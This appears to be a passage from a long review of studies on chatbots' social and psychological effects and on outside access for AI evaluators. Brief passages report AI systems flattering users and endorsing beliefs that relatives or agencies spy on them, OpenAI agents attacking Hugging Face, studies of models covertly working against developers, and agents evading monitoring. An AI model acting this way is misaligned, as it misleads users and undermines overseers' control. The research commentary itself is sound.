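In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The final sample had 981 people.

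People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the comparison was not randomised. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and also use the chatbot more.

Loneliness fell slightly across all nine groups over the four weeks, and participants also socialised slightly less. Every participant was assigned a chatbot, so a holiday or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

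At the same amount of daily use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but matching people on daily use partly undoes the random assignment. The version people got affected how long they talked, which averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore typical among engaging-voice users but unusually keen among text users.

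*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, has a better comparison. It looked at whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics over the same period, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues accept that people may act differently.

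In the original analysis, by contrast, personal conversations were associated with slightly lower emotional dependence than free-choice ones. Both results can be right because they concern different outcomes. The dependence scale measures distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Someone can decide that a chatbot is a good listener without being upset when it is unavailable.

### Warm chatbots and flattering ones

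In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

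In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over time. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A single-session test would have shown that people enjoy a warm chatbot, but not that the difference in engagement shrinks while attachment grows.

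Kirk and colleagues see a parallel with addiction, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. The evidence for that figure is weak, because it comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect regret that the trial was ending rather than an inability to stop. Because the researchers set the timetable, the trial could not show whether people would have used the chatbot too much if left to themselves.

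After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over one month, though a few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of chatbot flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their three-week trial, 1,364 American participants either held 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or were given no chatbot. Dropout was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without one, which had only two surveys to complete.

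The flattering group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would put the average member of the flattering group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The researchers registered social satisfaction in advance, but only as an exploratory measure. Only one of their four main outcomes clearly changed. People in the flattering group came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Flattery did not make them less humble or less likely to feel understood by other people. The conversation topics also involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery probably matters more than usual. The study compared the flattering chatbot with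 a neutral one, so the result does not show that a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

All of these trials gave people a chatbot, but in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took it away from people who already used one. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break instead of none, partly to make the two groups' expectations more alike.

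Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw other people in person more often. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader well-being. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This is a plausible explanation, but the comments overall were mixed. In the two-week group, 41.5% of comments described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change.

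Overall, 20% of participants dropped out, but 85.9% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since the bonus for staying off AI was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. If the larger bonus kept some people who would have quit the one-day group, they would make up about 13.5% of the two-week group's finishers. To account for the whole difference in loneliness, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's (0.10/0.135). That is a large drop for two weeks, so uneven dropout probably does not explain the entire result. It could explain part of it, and the evidence for the difference was only moderately strong (p = 0.028).

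Expectations are harder to rule out, because people knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel more connected as a result. But about a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished had used AI during the break, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who rely on it most may not have joined.

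### Why the findings on loneliness differ

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main social result | Who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or voice; three kinds of topic | Heavier users were lonelier, but they chose how much to talk | 981 in the final sample |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No difference in social health | 89% |
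| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults, three weeks | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations lower with flattery | 84.3% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after two weeks | 85.9% and 74.3% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different designs. Kirk and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, while Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. If any chatbot takes up time that people would otherwise spend with others, warm and cold versions could do so equally, and comparing them would not reveal this effect.

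The populations also differ. Zhao's participants were established users, and those who had held ChatGPT accounts the longest benefited most from stopping. A person who talks to an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day for a month may not have had time to stop asking colleagues for help.

In one trial, AI flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but did not change how much time they spent with others. In Zhao's trial, giving up AI increased contact with others but did not clearly change satisfaction. The two trials may not disagree, because Zhao's estimate for satisfaction was positive and only just missed statistical significance.

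It is still unclear whether heavy AI use causes loneliness or lonely people choose to use AI more. If heavy use caused the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern, which fits better with the second explanation, but their test was weak because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

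### Early signs of problematic use

Only one of these studies, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed the same people for a year. The researchers went back to 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment in 2024, and 114 of them (76.5%) answered a new survey in August 2025. The survey measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

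Problematic use was low, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, tended to score higher a year later. Overall motivation one standard deviation higher was associated with a problematic use score 0.37 points higher.

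Suh and colleagues suggest that motives could serve as an early warning of problematic use. But they did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some participants may already have had the problem when they reported their motives. The researchers also found that using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between motives and problematic use than how often people used it. But they measured the use of AI for feelings in the same survey as problematic use, and the scale they adapted for problematic use also covers turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. This overlap may partly explain why the two measures are related.

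In 2024, the experimenters asked some participants to use AI for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks. In a follow-up a year later, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between those people and the rest, though with only 114 people they could have missed a modest difference.

### Skills that people stop practising

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced the system, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

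A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same period. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. Doctors may also have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would matter to patients but could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

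A stronger study would introduce the system in randomly chosen clinics first, as the advice charity does with its offices. Every few months, all the doctors would also examine the same recorded colonoscopies without the system's help, so that differences between patients would not affect the comparison.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier evidence on lost skill, including the colonoscopy study, as largely correlational. The researchers ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and another worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the other group solved 74%.

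Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could get the answers from it. This excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the others, which left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In a second trial, the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available, and exclusions were about equal. The gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations (71% against 77%).

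The evidence that people also give up more easily is weaker. In the second trial, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the group without AI skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted quick answers may have cared less about the task, which paid the same whatever they scored.

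These trials lasted about 15 minutes. Going that long without practising fractions is far from losing the skill, and Liu and colleagues leave open what months of use would do. The colonoscopy study's results point in the same direction and cover a somewhat longer period, but it lacked the sound comparison that these trials had.

### What Claude conversations can reveal

Company logs cover far more people than any trial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic staff, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, by which they mean conversations that lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

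The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one pattern, the chatbot agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Across all three kinds of disempowerment, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

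Actual harm is much harder to see in a log. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had taken actions they regretted or that went against their values. They could detect these only when the user revealed them in the same conversation, so someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it the next day would usually not be counted.

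The study also could not link a user's conversations to each other, so it cannot show whether anyone became more dependent over time, or how many people were behind the 76 severe cases in 100,000 conversations.

The accuracy of the ratings is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This test is lenient, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. At such low rates, even rare false alarms could inflate the figures substantially. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would produce about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

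Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team looked for a trend in conversations on which users had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated more than 500,000 of these from between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential increased, especially from about June 2025. The models may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that complaints about mistakes made up less of the feedback and personal conversations made up more. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

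A company could learn much more by asking a sample of users for permission to link their conversations over a year and by surveying the same users about their lives. The logs would record what the chatbot did, and the surveys could reveal regrets or lost friendships that users never mentioned to it.

### Who is left after a year

The main drawback of a longer study is that more participants drop out. If a study loses 10% of its remaining participants every month, 28% are left after a year (0.9¹²). Kirk and colleagues lost 11% in four weeks, so this rate is realistic for a demanding study.

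Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect on loneliness in Zhao's trial, by comparing two groups once at the end. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they need about 1,570 people in each group. If only 28% stay in the study, they have to recruit about 11,000 people in total. Measuring everyone several times would reduce that number, but each extra survey gives people another reason to quit.

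Recruiting more people does not remove the bias that arises when those who leave a study differ from those who stay. Suppose a study follows 1,000 chatbot users, of whom 200 are lonely, and nobody's loneliness changes all year. Each month, 15% of the remaining lonely people and 9% of the remaining others leave. After a year, 28 lonely people and 258 others remain. The share of lonely people has dropped from 20% to 10%, and an analyst who ignored the dropouts would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had halved loneliness.

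Dropout was also uneven in the study by Suh and colleagues. Of the people who did not return, 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who did. The people who left were also younger and more impulsive. If such people are more prone to problematic use, the study underestimated how common it is.

Analysts can partly correct for dropout by giving more weight to participants who resemble those who left. Zhao and colleagues tried this and got similar results. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they relied mainly on a method that assumes data are "missing at random", meaning that people who left do not differ from those who stayed once the analysis accounts for everything the study recorded. The assumption fails if people leave because of something that happened after their last survey. For example, if someone became dependent on a chatbot after answering a survey in May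 and stopped responding in June because of it, the study would not record the dependence.

Suh and colleagues lost 23.5% of their participants over a year, far less than 72%, probably because they asked for only one survey. Their participants had also already proved reliable by completing the first five weeks. A year-long trial could lose fewer people by surveying most of them only every three or four months. It could also spend part of its budget on finding a random sample of those who left and asking them a few questions.

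### Being watched, new models and old consent

People who know that researchers are studying them may behave differently. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes. Most apparently did what the study required, which is a poor guide to how people use a chatbot they have chosen themselves. The questions can also affect people, since someone who has to rate their loneliness every week may start to think about it more. A comparison group that answers the same questions equally often removes most of this problem. The group without a chatbot in Ibrahim's trial answered only two surveys, so it did not serve this purpose.

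Researchers can check what people report against how they behave. At the end of Kirk's trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the difference is only suggestive.

A trial also has to deal with changes to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues ran an open model themselves. But the GPT-4o version was already more than a year old when Ibrahim's trial took place in early 2026. Over two years, a frozen model would become so outdated that people might leave the trial. Researchers could instead update the model for everybody on the same day and keep the difference they are studying, such as flattering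 or neutral instructions. After each update, they would have to check that the flattering version still flattered more. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by studying whether people used AI at all, but they could not learn which features mattered.

Consent can also become outdated over time. Someone who agrees in January to share conversations about recipes may by September be discussing a divorce, including private details about a spouse who never agreed to share them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they share during the study. Suh and colleagues did a simple version of this. They contacted only people who had agreed to be approached again, and asked them for new permission to take part and to link their new answers to their old ones. Each request gives participants another chance to leave, so better consent may increase dropout,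 and studies should plan their samples accordingly.

In a long trial of possibly harmful chatbots, researchers have to step in if a participant in the group using the flattering chatbot becomes isolated or talks about suicide, even though doing so changes the outcome they are measuring. Doctors have the same effect when they treat the patients a model flags. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. Researchers running a year-long trial would need to set out beforehand what triggers an intervention and when to stop the trial, and they should report how often they intervened in each group.

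## Who can carry out the study: access, independence and legal duties

The company that makes an AI model and the organisation that uses it hold most of the records a long-term study needs, and either can usually refuse to share them. An outside researcher who finds that an AI service has changed can therefore almost never look up what the provider altered at the time.

### What a study needs, and who has it

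| Record | Why a study needs it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version history, including instructions and safeguards | To connect a change in results with a cause | The provider for the model, the deployer for its own instructions and documents |
| Access to retired versions | To put new questions to old versions | The provider, unless it published the weights |
| Usage totals | To turn a count of failures into a rate | The provider for its own app, the deployer for its own service |
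| A sample of logs | To measure conduct in real use | The provider or the deployer; users have their own conversations |
| Notice of changes | To take a measurement before the change | The provider |

No single organisation holds all the data a long-term study needs. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, a developer may not know what its business customers do with a model unless they monitor its use and report back. The customers can't see what the developer changed. Often neither knows what happened to the user afterwards, though a hospital or benefits office may have a record of it.

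Retired versions are the hardest item to replace. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI still offered both. If researchers think of a harm only after a version becomes unavailable, they will have no baseline for it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give outsiders access to them.

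The advice charity has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Its protocol runs old and new versions side by side for four weeks after each known update, so it needs the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available for at least that long. It also needs the right to keep logs for the whole two years and to publish without the supplier's approval. A large supplier may refuse these terms to a small customer. The charity could then use a model with published weights on servers it controls, if one is good enough for benefits advice.

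### Four routes for outsiders

| Route | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interfaces | How a service answers chosen questions | Real users, and often the app itself | Nobody directly, but the provider can close the account |
| Donated conversations | What happened to the same person over months | People who don't volunteer | The donor can withdraw; the provider has no say |
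| Privacy-preserving summaries | Trends across millions of users | Individual cases, and anything the company chose not to count | The company |
| Negotiated access | Internal tests, logs and unreleased models | Whatever the contract excludes | Depends on the contract |

Researchers should make more use of donated chat histories. Many chatbots let people download their own history, and a volunteer who shares a year of it gives researchers conversations linked to the same person, which Anthropic's study of disempowerment lacked. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and may delete the conversations that matter most.

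Summaries protect users' privacy better but reveal less. Rao and colleagues report that the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude, describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". A company that publishes only broad topics can show that more people are asking about health, but not whether the answers got worse for people writing in Polish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

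Negotiated access changed considerably in 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts, which required outside assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the wording of the contracts allowed it to block publication.

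In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that both companies still sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets.

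Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

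OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors, each with its own subject and terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
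| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar conduct | Six weeks from early December; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors disclosed them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to defend for a gradual decline in an AI system's conduct, because a warning helps users and gives attackers little.

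The individual contracts contain some useful protections. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

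Critics say this access falls well short of what OpenAI promised, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

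### Whether the new arrangements are long-term studies

So far these assessments are not long-term studies of systems in use, although METR's work could become one. Six weeks and four months are about as long as the outside audits of chatbots described earlier, and the OpenAI assessments mostly concern models in training or in use inside the company. They may reveal serious dangers, but a hospital can't use them to find out whether its chatbot misses more emergencies than it did last year.

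The publications listed in METR's *Updates* show what a series of reviews might look like. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research in May 2026 and reviewed the next edition in November. But both times METR was judging an argument that Anthropic wrote, so a better verdict could mean lower risk or just a better-written report. In May, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the review changed.

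METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to a baseline. It covers one four-week window at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR (2025) had planned to repeat such assessments periodically and to judge each company as a whole, which avoids the problem of models going out of date. If METR asks the same companies the same questions every year, it will have a long-term study of how they manage risk. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

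Redaction is a bigger problem for a series of reports than for a single one, because readers can't tell whether anything has improved if a company hides different figures each year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One remedy would be to publish confidential figures only relative to the first year's. For example, a company that won't reveal how often its agents evade monitoring could still let METR report that the rate is 1.4 times the baseline.

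A series of voluntary tests can also stop at any time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model at the time to the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. Missing models can bias such a series, as dropouts can bias a trial.

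Evaluators' independence is also disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed the ties itself. Its blunt statement about the redactions is some evidence that it will embarrass a company that gives it access, but doesn't show what it would do if a finding put that access at risk.

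Payment raises a similar concern. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work.

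### What companies disclose to everyone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford researchers and colleagues, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Long-term studies most need information on the last two.

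The fall in scores is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and new questions about usage data and monitoring. Comparing only the companies and questions that appear in both editions would measure the trend better. Companies also earn points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the scores, includes a question about which of several methods the developer used to acquire its data. A company can answer that question fully even if its service is getting worse.

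### Incidents, procedures and outcomes

Laws on AI create three kinds of recurring duty, which produce different information. Suppose the hospital chatbot starts to miss twice as many emergencies. A duty to report incidents might bring one death to a regulator's attention. Under a duty to audit procedures, an auditor would check whether the hospital reviews conversations as often as its policy says, and the hospital could pass. Only a duty to measure outcomes would show what share of emergencies the chatbot misses. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI governance has concentrated on internal processes and neglected independent evidence about outcomes.

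| Law | Incidents | Procedures | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to the authorities | Checks before sale | The provider monitors performance under its own plan |
| US medical-device law | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Inspections of quality systems | Only if the FDA orders a study or the company commits to one |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Within 15 days | Developers publish a safety framework | No |
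| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Developers publish a safety framework | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not its distinctive feature | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Yearly figures on who gets selected |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a long-term study. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. But the provider chooses the measures and does not have to publish the results. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months, but a two-year study needs logs kept for two years.

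Papakonstantinou and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date for monitoring high-risk systems under Article 72, as in the original Act. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even under the original date, no provider would yet have completed a year of this monitoring, so there is no evidence about how well Article 72 works.

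In the United States, the FDA can order follow-up studies of some medical devices, but it does not automatically order them for devices that contain AI. A company can file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a device and how the company will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, those updates don't need a new application. If companies published the results, these plans could give researchers a dated record of changes and tests. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

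The state laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its law, SB 53, also covers some cases in which a developer loses control of a model. The law would not normally cover a chatbot that told one patient with a heart attack to wait. From 2027 California must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, but without usage figures a rise in reports will be hard to interpret, as it is in other incident collections.

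Illinois's audits will be the first annual audits of large AI developers required by a US state. Their value to researchers will depend on what the auditors check. If the auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, ten years of audits could show perfect compliance with a framework that the developer had weakened each year. The auditors could reduce this risk by recording every change to the framework and reporting the same few measures each year alongside their verdict.

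### New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City has the longest experience with a recurring duty of this kind. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

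The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women in one year, and 30% of men and 24% of women in the next. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although the tool selected a smaller share of women. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job well. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and go on using the tool.

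For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and 13 notices to applicants. Employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that their software doesn't "substantially assist" the people who hire. Outsiders cannot tell whether these employers are complying, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

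This loophole probably distorts the published results too. Employers whose tools do badly have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply, so published audits may overrepresent the better tools.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software ranked them. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

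The law also does not create a record over time. Employers have to post only their most recent audit, so last year's figures can disappear when they post new ones. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a ratio can change because the mix of employers changed. A city could find out whether hiring tools were becoming fairer using existing measures of bias, but it would need a public register of the tools, an archive of every audit, and separate figures for the employers that appear in consecutive years.

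### Should companies have to give access?

The best argument for mandatory access is that voluntary disclosure puts the companies that disclose most at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company which documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors, regulators and people who might sue, while a rival that says little avoids these risks. Requiring all companies to give access would remove much of that disadvantage and prevent a provider from ending a study just as the results turned bad.

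Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator makes the decision. A similar rule for widely used AI services could cover all five records listed at the start of this section.

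Privacy is the most serious objection. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and companies have promised privacy to business customers, as Rao and colleagues report. Removing names may not be enough, because times and other details can identify a person. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by sending their analysis to the company, which runs it on the logs and returns only totals. A common safeguard is to withhold small counts, but this can hide the rare failures that matter. If the hospital chatbot misses five emergencies a month among patients who write in Spanish, a rule against publishing counts below ten would hide every month's figure. A three-month total of 15 could be published, but the warning would come later.

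Totals aren't enough to judge whether the advice was safe, so somebody has to read conversations. Researchers could ask a random sample of users for consent to read theirs, or approved reviewers could read them on the company's premises. Some risk of a leak would remain. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) describes precautions such as code names for unreleased models and separate copies of its software that only the people working on an evaluation can open.

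The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on what data a study needs. METR was examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the evidence could plausibly have helped competitors. A study of a deployed service mostly needs error rates, dates of changes and amounts of use, which reveal little about how to build a model. A provider might reasonably want to delay the release of detailed usage figures by a few months, but it has a much weaker case for concealing that it replaced a model.

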